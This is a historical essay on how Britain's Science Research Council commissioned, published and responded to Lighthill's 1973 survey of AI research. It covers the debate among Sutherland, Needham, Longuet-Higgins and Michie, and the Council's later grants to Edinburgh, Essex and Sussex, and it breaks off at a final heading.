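# The UK Science Research Council's 1973 policy response to the Lighthill Report

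## Why the Science Research Council commissioned a review of artificial intelligence

In April 1973 the Science Research Council (SRC), the main public funder of British university science, published *Artificial Intelligence: A Paper Symposium*. It contained a preface stating the Council's position, a critical survey of artificial intelligence (AI) by the mathematician Sir James Lighthill, and four replies. The survey soon became known as the Lighthill Report, and later writers have often blamed it for an "AI winter", a period in which the field lost funding and confidence. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), an article by the Royal Society's modern records archivist, calls the report's impact "seismic" and says that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. Whether that is right depends partly on what the Council was already funding in 1971 and why it then sought an outsider's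 advice.

### The Council and its committees

The SRC was founded in 1965 as a result of the Trend Committee's official enquiry into how Britain organised its civil science. According to the Centre for Computing History's *Science Research Council* page, it became the Science and Engineering Research Council in 1981. Its work ranged from particle physics to the royal observatories, and AI was a very small part of it.

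The Council had several Boards with specialist committees under them, but AI had no committee of its own. Most AI applications went to the Computing Science Committee, which belonged to the Engineering Board. Applications for psychological work on thought and language went to the Biological Sciences Committee, under the Science Board. Committee members did much of the judging themselves. The Bodleian Libraries' *Science Research Council (S.R.C.) Computing Science Committee* catalogue describes how the Oxford computer scientist Christopher Strachey, a member from 1965 to 1968, visited university teams and refereed their applications. The committees then passed their recommendations up to the Boards and the Council.

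Separate committees could decide on individual grants, but they were less suited to deciding whether the grants belonged to one subject. An engineering committee could ask whether a program was good computing, and a biological committee could ask whether it revealed anything about brains, but neither had to say whether AI was a field that the Council should support. In the *Lighthill Report*, which Chilton Computing reproduces online, Lighthill says the official reason for his survey was that applications had grown so numerous, and came from so many disciplines, that the Council needed a general view of its own.

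### British AI by 1971

Edinburgh dominated British artificial intelligence research. Donald Michie, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, started a small research group there in 1963, and it became the Experimental Programming Unit in 1965. In 1966 the university created the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. According to Williams's *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics*, a large SRC grant paid for the new department, which depended on Michie, Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Richard Gregory.

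Michie, Longuet-Higgins and Gregory wanted different things from their department at Edinburgh. Longuet-Higgins was a theoretical chemist who had become interested in how the brain stores and retrieves information, and Gregory was a psychologist. The University of Edinburgh's history says that the two were at Cambridge planning a brain research institute when Michie persuaded them to join him. Michie was chiefly interested in design principles for intelligent machines, and his side of the department built experimental robots. Longuet-Higgins worked on memory, on programs that could follow music and English, and on a computer-assisted typewriter with a crude form of predictive text. The SRC was therefore funding both a robotics programme and a psychology programme, which its committees would normally have handled separately.

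The alliance did not last. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970, with money from the Medical Research Council. He had chaired the department and done much of its routine administration, and Bushell attributes part of the later friction to the question of who should take over this work. Competition for computer time added to the friction, and the university eventually considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate department. The sociologist James Fleck, quoted in Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), thought that AI's publicity and light teaching duties had also attracted hostility from colleagues outside the department who had heavy teaching loads.

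Sussex had the other main group. Stuart Sutherland was professor of experimental psychology there, and Max Clowes worked on machine vision. There were smaller efforts at Essex, where R. A. Brooker was a leading computer scientist, and at Aberdeen, where Ted Elcock's group developed a forerunner of logic programming. In the Chilton Computing text, Michie puts the American effort at no less than twenty times the British one. Sutherland thought much of the British work on basic AI was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories, but Michie rejected that judgement.

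According to Bushell, the Council commissioned the report because it was concerned that British AI research was not delivering the results it had promised, and it seems to have worried about the cost of computers as well. Both Edinburgh and Sussex wanted to buy expensive American hardware. Edinburgh wanted the PDP-10, later sold as the DECsystem-10, which most American AI researchers used. The machine appealed partly for its design and partly because AI programs of the time depended on special programming languages that were available for it but hardly at all for British computers. Without a PDP-10, a British group had to rewrite a program before trying it. The Council therefore had to consider the expense and the import of a foreign computer as well as the merits of the science.

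### What the Council's own computer scientists advised

The Council had specialist advice on machine intelligence. In 1972 it published its *Policy and Programme Review of Research and Training in Computing Science*, with an appendix by a panel on long-range research. The panel considered machine intelligence important in the long term and recommended special encouragement for it. Michie cited the panel's view approvingly and stressed that its members were computer professionals.

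The panel had trouble saying what the area was for. Its list included computational logic, picture processing, the analysis of real scenes, the robot as an analytical tool, and the storage of organised information in computers. In his comment on the Chilton Computing page, Longuet-Higgins complained that these topics were linked only by the panel's belief that none of them required the study of human thought or perception. By that test, he said, analytical chemistry would qualify. He also doubted that anyone would get far with logic or vision while ignoring how people reason and see. Michie, who was at the same university and had shared a grant with him, disagreed about what the Council would be funding. He saw the field as a search for general principles that would also bring economic benefits.

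Lighthill expected the Council to read his report alongside this review and a 1972 report on neurobiology by a joint panel of the SRC and the Medical Research Council. His was the only one of the three that tried to judge AI as a whole.

### The commission

Brian Flowers, the physicist who chaired the SRC, wrote to Lighthill on 20 September 1971. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge and was famous for his work on fluids and jet engine noise. He had also run the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aeronautical laboratory, and in 1966 had co-written a minority report for a panel reviewing the Culham fusion laboratory. Although he knew a good deal about judging large research programmes, he knew almost nothing about AI, which the Council presented as a guarantee of fairness.

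Agar, a historian of science who worked through Lighthill's papers, argues that the Council gave a preliminary steer to a report that only appeared to be independent. Bushell, drawing on Agar's article, calls it quite a strong steer about what the report was expected to find.

The argument seems right, but the Council's steer cannot fully explain why Lighthill came down against general-purpose AI. Agar also found that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He might well have reached the same conclusion without prompting. If so, the Council steered the review as much by choosing Lighthill as by anything it told him, and the two influences would be hard to separate now.

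Lighthill's consultations continued into February 1972. His papers include a list of outside experts, among them the computer scientists Brooker and Roger Needham and, from the biological side, Gregory, Longuet-Higgins and the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner. He wrote to Michie on 16 February and, two days later, to Alan Cook, an Edinburgh geophysicist about to take a chair at Cambridge. Agar suspects that Cook may have been especially frank about his colleagues because he was leaving.

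The published report thanks some fifty people, but the length of the list is a little misleading. In *Part I Artificial Intelligence*, the separate text of Lighthill's survey, the list includes people whose published work he had studied as well as people who had written or spoken to him. Michie protested that Lighthill had read the leading Americans, including McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, but had never asked for their views. He also asked why Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robot work, which was a fair complaint because the report would be hardest on robots.

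Lighthill sent his report to Flowers on 23 March 1972. He later put his time at 39 full days, which came to £491.40 at £12.60 a day. This is consistent with his published statement that he had spent two months on the subject. The two men exchanged more letters in April. Agar lists the members of a group that Flowers was to chair as Lighthill, Needham, Sutherland, Brooker, the psychologist Donald Broadbent and the physiologist Giles Brindley. Nobody in the group came from Edinburgh. The text that the Council eventually printed is dated July 1972.

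### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill divided AI by its long-term purposes. Category A was advanced automation, or programs that do a practical, mathematical or scientific job in place of a person. His best example was DENDRAL, an American program that worked out the structure of a chemical compound from mass-spectrometer readings. Category C was the use of computers to model the central nervous system and psychological processes, for instance to test a theory of how part of the cerebellum works. He thought both categories had clear aims and natural links to other fields, A to engineering and C to biology and psychology.

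Category B lay between categories A and C. The letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean a device that mimics some human abilities without replacing people at any useful task. He included programs with no physical body, such as those that played chess or stacked simulated blocks on a simulated table. Researchers defended this work by arguing that it would contribute to both A and C. If it did not, Lighthill thought, AI was two separate subjects with some shared vocabulary rather than a single field.

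In a survey of British computing that the SRC published in 1965, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with advanced computer science and automation at one end and computer-based research on the nervous system at the other. He put a question mark on the bridge between them. Agar argues that Lighthill's scheme is so similar that it must have come, directly or indirectly, from Michie's. Lighthill went on to answer the question Michie had left open about the bridge.

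### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill found disappointment in all three categories and singled out one general cause. Researchers had failed to account for the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possible combinations exceeds what any computer can handle as a problem grows. Sutherland's reply gives the usual form of the argument. If a program has *n* alternatives at each step and must look *r* steps ahead, the number of paths grows as *n*^*r*.

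If a search has ten alternatives at each step, looking six steps ahead means checking 10^6, or a million, paths, and looking twelve steps ahead means checking 10^12, or a million million. A computer that checks a million paths a second finishes the first search in one second and the second in about eleven and a half days. A computer a thousand times faster gets only three steps further in the same time. This is why Lighthill did not expect better hardware to make the general methods work.

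Programs could avoid this problem by searching less. If a rule of thumb, or "heuristic", leaves only two alternatives worth trying at each step, twelve steps give 2^12, or 4,096, paths, which a computer can search easily. Lighthill observed that in practice such rules came from people who already understood the problem. He used chess as his test case. After some twenty-five years of effort, the best programs played like a good English county club player. He credited even that mainly to the human knowledge in the formula they used to score positions, with the computer supplying speed.

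Sutherland answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and were trying to find out how to express such knowledge in a program. So Lighthill's observation was sound, but it did not settle whether the research was worth funding.

### The verdict

Lighthill thought categories A and C had some respectable achievements as well as disappointments. A had produced DENDRAL and several useful programming languages, for which he gave B part of the credit, but governments had spent enormous sums on machine translation for very little. C had changed how psychologists thought about their problems and helped them discard theories that could not be made to work. He judged that B had failed as a bridge between A and C. Robots with a camera and a hand needed huge amounts of computer time to tell simple objects apart, and general problem-solving programs did poorly on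 actual problems. Meanwhile, respected scientists were still writing to Lighthill to predict machines cleverer than people by the year 2000, which plainly irritated him.

Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a program that could hold a conversation in English about blocks on a table. Lighthill admired the thesis and gave it a separate postscript, but he considered it mainly a contribution to the psychology of language, in category C. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the method from being extended to a much larger world.

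Lighthill's scheme left category B with whatever had not yet succeeded, because a robot that did something useful belonged by definition to A, and a program that threw light on the mind could go to C. Sutherland warned that Lighthill might be crediting C with the achievements of B. The evidence about robots and general problem-solvers was real, but how far it counted against B as a whole depended on how Lighthill had defined the categories.

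In the version of his report on the Chilton Computing site, Lighthill offers the Council no costed recommendations and leaves decisions on particular projects to its Boards and committees. He also states that the published version omits all his specific comments on British research. Readers in 1973 could therefore see his low opinion of robot-building in general, but not what he had told Flowers about Edinburgh. Michie asked in print whether the verdict on category B was meant to cover British robotics, and if so, why Lighthill had not said so plainly.

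## What the Council published in 1973 and what it said about future support

The Science Research Council departed from its usual practice by publishing Lighthill's survey before deciding how to respond to it. It wanted British scientists to discuss AI before it settled how much to spend on the field and how to divide the money. The paper symposium was therefore a consultation, and evidence that the Council cut AI funding has to come from the grants it made or refused afterwards.

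### From private advice to a public argument

Flowers was to chair a small group that would prepare an "office view" of the report. Agar's list of its members includes Lighthill, who was therefore due to help advise the Council on his own work. The Council later printed comments by two other members of the group, Sutherland and Needham.

Sutherland dated his comments, the longest defence of AI in the volume, August 1972, a month after Lighthill's text. The Council discussed the report in September and only then decided to publish it, along with some alternative opinions. Needham, Longuet-Higgins and Michie then commented on both Lighthill and Sutherland.

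Michie had also seen the report by August, and wrote a detailed critique that he did not publish. He also obtained part of the paper that Flowers submitted to the Council. Agar found a copy of its first thirty-five pages among Michie's papers. A correspondent identified only as "J" had sent it to Michie after getting it from Freddy Lines. Agar takes Lines to be a former colleague of Lighthill's at the Royal Aircraft Establishment.

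Printing the replies fit Lighthill's view that the Council should compare different informed opinions before it acted. He thought that where military agencies paid for research, scientists tended to hide their disagreements in the hope of getting more money for everyone, and that this was bad for a poorer country like Britain.

*Artificial intelligence*, by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, came out in April 1973 and contained a twenty-one-page survey and twenty-four pages of replies. Lighthill still had an advantage, because everyone who answered him had to argue about his categories A, B and C.

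### What the survey implied for funding

Lighthill gave no costed recommendations, but his account of the next twenty-five years made it fairly clear which work he would support. He expected advanced automation, his category A, to progress fastest where researchers took up practical problems and worked closely with control engineers. His example was a £40 million Japanese government programme to automate factory assembly. He expected computer models of the brain and mind, category C, to do best when their builders stayed close to psychology and neurobiology. If AI consisted only of A and C, he wrote, the two would warrant completely separate treatment in research support and the organisation of departments.

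Lighthill predicted that category B, the robots and general-purpose programs between categories A and C, would lose prestige and eventually money if it kept failing. Because he was telling this to the body that supplied much of the money, his prediction could easily help bring about that loss. He also described how some of the work could avoid it. Robots meant for practical tasks such as engineering assembly would join category A, while programs that researchers could compare with human language or problem-solving would join C. A British group could redescribe its next application accordingly, without waiting for the Council to announce a policy.

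In the text that Chilton Computing reproduces, Sutherland read Lighthill as recommending support for good work in A and C, and did not think anyone would object to that; the dispute was over B.

### Sutherland's case for basic research

Sutherland kept the letter B but made it stand for "basic". The aim of this work, he said, was to find out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour, describe them formally and discover any general principles behind them. Researchers did not have to show that a mechanism was the cheapest way to do a job, or that any animal used it.

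Sutherland defended robots on the same grounds. A person who types a description of a scene into a computer has already done much of the work of seeing, usually without noticing, whereas a machine with a camera has to do that work itself. Researchers had learned from such machines that shadows and poor lighting hid some edges of an object and created false lines elsewhere. Programs therefore needed information about what solid objects could look like to work out which lines were real edges. Sutherland considered this a scientific result, whether or not the robot was useful.

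Although he defended the subject, he was cautious about funding it. He thought there was little first-class basic AI in Britain and that it would not be profitable to spend a large sum, such as £1 million, immediately, because the country had too few trained people to use it well. The only postgraduate course in the subject, at Edinburgh, taught too much conventional mathematics and logic, in his opinion.

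Sutherland wanted the Council to begin by getting good young researchers to the main American laboratories, particularly Minsky's at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and then back to Britain. He suggested that it might also try to attract some Americans. He thought neither group would get much done in Britain without a PDP-10, so he recommended giving them access to one. Anyone in Britain who could make a real contribution to basic AI should, in his view, get generous support for five to seven years, including a PDP-10 and plenty of studentships.

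This support would be selective, because the Council would choose particular people instead of financing the whole field. Sutherland and Lighthill disagreed about the value of basic AI, but Sutherland did not ask the Council to fund all the basic AI research already under way in Britain. The Council could have followed his advice and still refused many applications from existing groups.

### Did automation and psychology depend on basic AI?

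Sutherland also argued that neglecting B would damage the two categories Lighthill wanted to keep. He thought nearly all the important new concepts had come from B. These included list processing, which lets a program build and rearrange chains of symbols without fixing their size in advance, and backtracking, in which a program that reaches a dead end returns to an earlier choice and tries another. People working on automation were under pressure to find the cheapest solution and had little time to develop general methods. Automatic landing systems for aircraft, for instance, followed a radio beam, so their builders did not need to understand how a pilot thinks.

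Sutherland's other reason was that some people should train in AI first, through basic research, and move into the other areas later. He thought automation problems required too much specialist knowledge to be good teaching examples, and that students of category C had to learn psychology and neurobiology as well as programming.

Needham, who worked at Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, rejected the first argument almost item by item. He said that backtracking was an old programming technique and that storing knowledge as a procedure was nearly as old as programming, since a table may hold the address of a program that calculates a value instead of the value itself. Sutherland had credited recent AI research with discovering that a program must consider a sentence's meaning before it can finish analysing the grammar. Needham had met that idea sixteen years earlier in computational linguistics,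 and it had not been new then. He thought machine translation, which had failed as a technology, deserved some of the credit AI was getting.

He did allow that AI researchers had packaged such techniques attractively in programming languages, and that LISP, the main American AI language, was interesting in itself. He also named one general principle that the field had found, the Hart–Nilsson–Raphael theorem. It concerns a program searching a network for the shortest route to a goal. For each point *n* that it reaches, the program adds the distance travelled so far, *g*(*n*), to an estimate of the distance remaining, *h*(*n*):

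*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

It always continues from the point with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, it is guaranteed to select a shortest route. On a road map, the straight-line distance to the destination is never too high, because no road can be shorter. The proof also applies to a puzzle, with positions in place of towns and moves in place of roads. Needham nevertheless doubted that there were many more principles like it to find.

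Needham had the stronger argument on the history of ideas, and John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, later conceded part of his case. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), McCarthy called the field's contribution to practical applications significant but mostly peripheral to its central problems. He had created LISP, and he admitted that the ideas other programmers borrowed from it were not specific to AI. He wrote that these ideas might have been developed without AI, though in fact they were not. He made an exception for DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Lighthill admired, and for some newer programming languages.

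Needham did not answer Sutherland's argument that basic AI trained people who then strengthened other fields. This was perhaps Sutherland's better argument, since it would hold even if every technique on his list had come from somewhere else. It was also hard to test in Britain, where by his own account a student could hardly get adequate training in AI, so the evidence would have had to come mostly from the United States.

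Needham broadly agreed with Lighthill, but did not conclude that the Council should stop funding AI. He thought it would be disastrous to decide that the whole subject was bad, because that would penalise sound attempts to make computers do complicated new things, and just as disastrous to give the subject privileged access to money. He called AI a "rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities, which he thought was too indefinite for a single Council policy. He therefore favoured judging each project separately, which the Council's committees were already set up to do.

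### Two kinds of advice from Edinburgh

Longuet-Higgins and Michie both led groups at Edinburgh, and both had an interest in the outcome. They gave the Council quite different advice.

Longuet-Higgins thought Lighthill was right to ask whether each project was meant as technology or as science. For technology, he thought the Council should ask exactly what the project was supposed to achieve, what resources it needed and how likely it was to succeed. On that basis, he shared Lighthill's doubts about robots. He saw AI's scientific value in what it could reveal about human thought and perception. He suggested that the sciences it served, including logic, linguistics, psychology and parts of physiology, might together be called "cognitive science".

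Longuet-Higgins had one disagreement with Lighthill. He thought that Lighthill, by tying category C closely to the nervous system, had given too much weight to the brain's hardware and too little to its software. He argued that understanding a computing system requires studying its programs as well as its circuits. A psychologist could turn a theory of how people understand a sentence into a program, run it and see at once where it failed. He expected the most valuable AI research for some time to be of this kind. He also had some sympathy for Sutherland's "basic" AI, because the same problem kept turning up in different parts of cognitive science. Reading bad handwriting and following a conversation at a noisy party both seemed to require combining a wide range of knowledge very quickly.

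Longuet-Higgins did not ask for a particular sum or machine. But his advice would have favoured groups like his own Theoretical Psychology Unit, and Michie would have had to justify his robots as engineering.

Michie thought the whole comparison with engineering was mistaken. Lighthill had treated building robots as the purpose of category B, and Michie replied that a robot was test equipment, like a wind tunnel. Aircraft designers and people who study bird flight are connected by the theory of aerodynamics, not by wind tunnels. Michie called the equivalent theory for AI "intelligence theory", meaning the design principles of intelligent systems wherever they occur, and admitted that it was still primitive.

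The wind tunnel analogy is a good answer to the charge that robots did no useful work, since a wind tunnel is useful for research even though it carries no passengers. It is less convincing as a defence of what robot research had discovered. Engineers could already use aerodynamics to design aircraft, whereas Michie was asking the Council to pay for experiments in the hope that a comparable theory would follow. He listed some results, including theorems about guided search and methods for learning from examples, but did not show that they formed a single science.

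He wanted researchers to choose their own problems and the Council to judge them by whether they improved computer programming and produced more expressive languages. That would give a robotics group much more freedom than the questions Longuet-Higgins proposed would. He expected the economic benefits to be easier programming and new applications that would help Britain compete with other countries.

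His most definite request was for PDP-10s. He found the dependence on American machines embarrassing and proposed that British programmers end it by developing a full range of AI software for British computers. He thought the project could reach full speed by about 1977 if preliminary studies began immediately. The programmers would need at least one PDP-10, he argued, because they could not plan a replacement for American facilities without using them.

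Sutherland and Michie agreed about the PDP-10 but disagreed about who should handle the grants. Sutherland suggested moving basic AI from the Engineering Board to a special panel under the Science Board, which would also fund formal linguistics and the psychology of thought and language. He pointed out that the Council already had a similar panel for enzymes. Michie preferred to leave the machine-oriented work with the Engineering Board and the brain-oriented work with the Science Board. This was close to the separate treatment that Lighthill had described, though Michie meant basic AI to survive on the engineering side.

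The Council therefore had no agreed alternative to Lighthill's view. None of the four asked it to abandon AI, but a Council member who wanted to refuse a robotics grant could cite an Edinburgh professor in support.

### The public response

Michie made his case in print about two months before the volume containing Lighthill's survey appeared. *New Scientist* carried his article "Machine intelligence in the bicycle shed" on 22 February 1973, and the next day *Nature* published a longer one, "Machines and the theory of intelligence", which set out problems for the field to solve.

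On 9 May Lighthill debated Michie, Gregory and McCarthy at the Royal Institution in London for the BBC television series *Controversy*. Chilton Computing dates the programme to June. The debate let McCarthy answer Lighthill in front of an audience, but the Council already had the finished report.

More Americans objected. Agar cites a letter to Flowers of 16 May from Nils Nilsson and ten colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute, Stanford University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California. Charles Rosen, also of the Stanford Research Institute, wrote on 1 June. The objectors knew the research well but had an obvious interest in its reputation. Nilsson had also written a favourable outside assessment of one of Michie's Edinburgh groups, which Michie cited in his reply.

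The argument was still going on in December, when a correspondent named Rutovitz wrote to Edwards, presumably the physicist Sam Edwards, who had succeeded Flowers as the Council's chairman. Rutovitz offered a practical example of category B, a "crawler" that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California was planning to send to Mars. A radio signal takes several minutes to reach Mars, so a driver on Earth could not steer the vehicle around every rock, which made it a sensible case for research on robots that see and plan. But Lighthill had already put exploration in hostile environments under category A, so he could have accepted the example without changing his mind about B.

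McCarthy criticized those definitions in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1974. He argued that the three categories left out the field's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem-solving independently of both applications and living brains. A chess player needs to look ahead whether the player is a person or a machine, so the problem itself is worth studying.

He used chess to show what such a study could discover. Experiments showed that choosing which moves to examine mattered more than the formula for scoring positions. The first chess programmers had assumed the opposite, as Lighthill did. When a program blundered, it was usually because it had not examined the right line of play. Modern programs therefore put more effort into selecting moves, and often used simpler scoring formulas than older ones.

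McCarthy also answered Lighthill's aircraft example. Conventional engineering worked well when a runway was straight, clear and equipped with radio signals, he wrote, but a system that had to find an unprepared dirt strip by sight, tell it apart from a road and avoid cows and potholes would need AI. He acknowledged that AI was not close to ready for this.

McCarthy also criticized his own field. He complained that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and published the result without explaining how the program worked or what anyone had learned from it. He called this the "look ma, no hands" disease. Others worked only on theories that they could already express in mathematics, or announced a general scheme for intelligence and made predictions that it could not fulfil. He considered AI only moderately successful so far, with solid progress perhaps faster than in most social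 sciences and slower than in many physical sciences. A grants committee could have used these complaints to tell strong applications in basic AI from weak ones.

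## What the Council funded and refused from 1972 to 1981

The Science Research Council went on judging AI applications one at a time, much as Needham had advised, and never announced that it would stop supporting the field. It let a grant to Aberdeen lapse and turned down Edinburgh's robotics proposals, but it paid for new work at Essex and Sussex and gave AI researchers the American computer they had been asking for.

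### Two routes to a grant

The Computing Science Committee, under the Engineering Board, continued to handle AI as a branch of computing. The Council also set up a new panel for cognitive science, as Longuet-Higgins called the field. Sutherland had asked for a special panel, but he wanted it to take charge of basic AI. The Council's arrangement was closer to Lighthill's view that automation and the study of the mind deserved separate treatment.

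Applicants had to promise different results depending on the route they chose. Computer scientists would ask whether a project improved programming or could do a useful job, while judges of cognitive science would ask what it explained about people. A program that picked out objects in a television picture might satisfy neither group, at least for some years. It could be too slow for a factory and work quite differently from human sight, yet still show what information any machine needs in order to see.

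Sutherland called this work basic AI. No rule excluded it, but it was no committee's main business, and each committee could reasonably think the other should pay for it. An applicant's safest course was to find a practical or psychological problem that required the same research.

### The grant to Aberdeen

Aberdeen lost its support before the public argument began. Ted Elcock's group there had built a programming language called Absys ("Aberdeen System") in the late 1960s. The programmer wrote statements that had to be true, and the system worked out how to satisfy them, whereas most languages of the time required the programmer to put instructions in the right order. Given *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* = 3, in either order, Absys could find that *y* was 7. If a statement allowed several possibilities, the system tried one and went back to another when it met a contradiction.

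The Council did not renew the Aberdeen group's grant in 1972. The published Lighthill report came out too late to influence that decision, but Lighthill had sent his survey to Flowers that March, so his opinion may have reached the people who made it. Lighthill removed his comments on British research before publication, so it is hard to tell whether he had mentioned Aberdeen. The case is therefore weak evidence that the report reduced funding, although later accounts of a general collapse can easily include it.

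The loss looks more serious in hindsight because Absys anticipated logic programming, which became one of the strongest parts of British AI later in the decade.

### Edinburgh's assembly robot

The refusal that attracted most attention was at Edinburgh. In a press report dated 1 June, Alan Cane wrote that the Council, which had financed Michie's work since 1963, had failed to renew his main grant. The SIGART Newsletter (1973), the bulletin of an American society of AI researchers, reprinted the report. According to Cane, money from continental Europe was keeping the team together. Michie said the team was living "from hand to mouth" and expected it to break up if no more support arrived by the end of the year.

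The team had just achieved an impressive result with its robot, Freddy. Patricia Ambler, a team member, described the machine in the same issue. It had a movable table, a mechanical hand hanging above it and two television cameras. One camera showed the whole table at an angle, and the other showed small areas in detail from directly above. The hand could rise, fall and turn, and it gripped objects between two flat palms with force sensors in them. A small Honeywell computer connected this equipment to a larger British computer, an ICL 4130, which ran the main programs.

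Freddy could build a toy without further help after someone tipped a boxful of parts onto the table. It separated the heap, recognised the parts it needed, laid them out neatly and assembled them by touch. Factory machines of the period generally needed every part to arrive in a known position, so coping with a heap was an advance. The researchers could also teach Freddy to build a different toy, which took an hour or two of showing it the new parts and a day or two of programming the movements.

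Freddy took about an hour and a half to assemble one toy, so no manufacturer would have bought it, and its method was not a theory of how a person assembles a toy. It therefore fitted neither of the Council's two routes, although it was good evidence that a computer could combine vision, touch and planning in one task.

Michie might have had more success if he had presented his robot project as engineering from the start. Lighthill had included the assembly of whole products in category A, and in the Chilton Computing text he reports the argument that such work was far beyond conventional control engineering. But Michie had told the Council that a robot was test equipment for a general theory of intelligence. By June 1973 he was considering an industrial version of the project and talking to W. B. Heginbotham, who led a robotics group in production engineering at Nottingham. Lighthill's categories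 encouraged this kind of redescription, but it came too late for Michie's main grant.

Nilsson and ten colleagues wrote to Flowers that Edinburgh's work was technically comparable with the leading American projects, which contradicts Sutherland's low estimate of British basic research. Freddy's performance supports the Americans' judgment, at least on robotics. The Council could still have decided that a sound project was not worth its cost, but technical backwardness is a poor explanation for this refusal.

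### The division of the Edinburgh department

The university had its own reasons to reorganise. It had already replaced the original department with a School of Artificial Intelligence made up of separate units, but the senior staff still did not get on. A committee under the physicist Norman Feather reviewed the arrangement and recommended in 1974 that Edinburgh keep AI but abolish the School.

Most of the remaining researchers joined a new Department of Artificial Intelligence under Bernard Meltzer, while Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex. Michie received his own unit, and the University of Edinburgh's *Images relating to the History of Artificial Intelligence, Computer Science* lists him as director of the Machine Intelligence Research Unit from 1974 to 1984. He turned increasingly to chess endgames and to programs that learned rules from examples, neither of which required a robot.

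The split weakened Edinburgh as a single large centre, but it let the new department make proposals without defending Michie's whole programme. Robin Popplestone and Ambler stayed and continued to work on robotics. They developed RAPT, a language in which an engineer could describe an assembly by stating, for example, that one face of a part should lie against another or that a shaft should fit into a hole. The system worked out the positions from these relationships. RAPT addressed a recognisable industrial problem, the labour of programming a robot, and did not require a robot that could sort out a heap of parts by sight.

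Michie's warning that Britain would lose people was partly right. Harry Barrow, who had worked on Freddy's vision, went to the Stanford Research Institute in California. Others moved within Britain. Pat Hayes, who had worked on logic at Edinburgh, was at Essex by July 1973, when he published a long criticism of Lighthill.

### Essex and Sussex

The Council supported work at Essex by Michael Brady and his colleagues on a program to read handwritten coding sheets. Programmers commonly wrote their programs on printed forms with a box for each character, and an operator then typed them onto punched cards. A machine that could read the forms would save the typing. Lighthill had placed handwriting recognition in category A, but warned that it was incomparably harder than reading print.

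The project gave researchers a practical reason to study a general problem in vision. A badly written "O" may look exactly like a zero, so a program that examines only the shape cannot always tell them apart. But the sheets contained FORTRAN programs, and FORTRAN has strict rules. The first five columns of a line are reserved for a numerical label, so a round mark there should be a zero. Further along the line, the surrounding characters may show which reading makes a legal instruction.

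Sutherland had defended robot vision on very similar grounds. The Essex project applied the same principle to ink on paper, and its result had an obvious use. The grant suggests that the Council would still fund basic research when researchers tied it to a specific task.

Sussex grew during the same years. Sutherland and Max Clowes were already there, and Longuet-Higgins, one of the Council's most influential advisers on the subject, joined them in 1974. The philosopher Aaron Sloman, the philosopher and psychologist Margaret Boden, and Clowes helped to build a teaching programme in cognitive studies, which partly addressed Sutherland's complaint that British students had almost nowhere to train.

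The Council paid for Sloman's POPEYE project there in the second half of the 1970s. POPEYE read words from pictures in which letters overlapped and stray dots covered parts of them. It grouped dots into lines, pairs of lines into bars, bars into letters and letters into a word, but it could start one stage before finishing the last. If it had found enough letters to suggest "EXIT", it could use that guess to interpret the remaining doubtful marks.

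POPEYE was general vision research and had less practical use than Freddy. But Sloman could present it as a study of how perception might work, in people as well as machines, and it needed no mechanical hand or moving table. Its grant makes it hard to argue that the Council rejected everything in category B. The Council seems to have objected more to expensive robots, or perhaps to the group that built Freddy, than to research on general mechanisms of intelligence.

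### The DEC-10

The Council eventually gave Edinburgh the PDP-10 that Michie and Sutherland had both requested, by then called the DEC-10. It is unclear when the Council approved the purchase, but Edinburgh researchers were doing important work on the machine by 1977.

The computer belonged to the Council's Interactive Computing Facility, which served university engineers in general. The facility came out of a reorganisation that *Computing at Chilton*, a history of the Council's computing laboratories, lists under 1975. The Council closed its Atlas Computer Laboratory and assigned fifty-five staff-years to the new service. AI researchers therefore got the machine through a decision about engineering computing, which did not require the Council to endorse AI as a field.

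David Warren used the DEC-10 at Edinburgh to build a fast version of Prolog, a logic programming language. As in Absys, the programmer states facts and rules and leaves much of the search to the system. Prolog can use a list of parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent to find either someone's grandparents or their grandchildren, without a separate program for each. Warren's compiler translated such rules into DEC-10 machine instructions. In 1977 he and his colleagues reported that compiled Prolog was comparable in speed to LISP, which answered a common objection that logic was too slow to be a practical programming language.

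A list of grants to AI projects would miss this support, since the money went to a shared facility.

### The lack of annual totals

No consistent annual series of the Council's AI spending between 1972 and 1981 has been found, in its own reports or elsewhere. The Council would have had difficulty producing one, because different committees awarded AI grants and no single budget heading covered them. A total that included psychology and the DEC-10 could rise in a year when a total for robotics fell.

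A funding total could also count either the value of new grants or the money spent each year. If the Council awarded £90,000 over three years, for example, the first method would show £90,000 in one year and nothing afterwards, while the second would show £30,000 a year. Inflation also makes the years hard to compare, because British prices roughly tripled between 1973 and 1981, and a grant of the same amount in pounds could buy only about a third as much by the end of the period.

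The scattered figures from 1973 do not fill the gap. An article by Allen Hammond in *Science*, reprinted in the SIGART Newsletter, put American federal support at about $6 million a year, with $4.5 million from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and $1.5 million from the National Science Foundation. Michie had said the American effort was at least twenty times the British. If he meant money, British spending would have been at most about £120,000. But Cane reported that Edinburgh alone had fifty staff and half as many technicians. Divided among those seventy-five people, £120,000 would have been only £1,600 each, with nothing left for equipment. The figures are evidently based on different definitions, or leave out salaries that the university and other bodies paid.

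There is better evidence that the expansion computer scientists had proposed before Lighthill's survey appeared did not take place. According to Cane, the Council's computing science review had recommended about £500,000 for machine intelligence and at least one new major centre. Michie still hoped in June 1973 that the Council would accept this advice. According to the Chilton Computing site, the next attempt at a major AI activity did not come until September 1982. The existing groups kept much of their work going.

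### Did support end in all but two universities?

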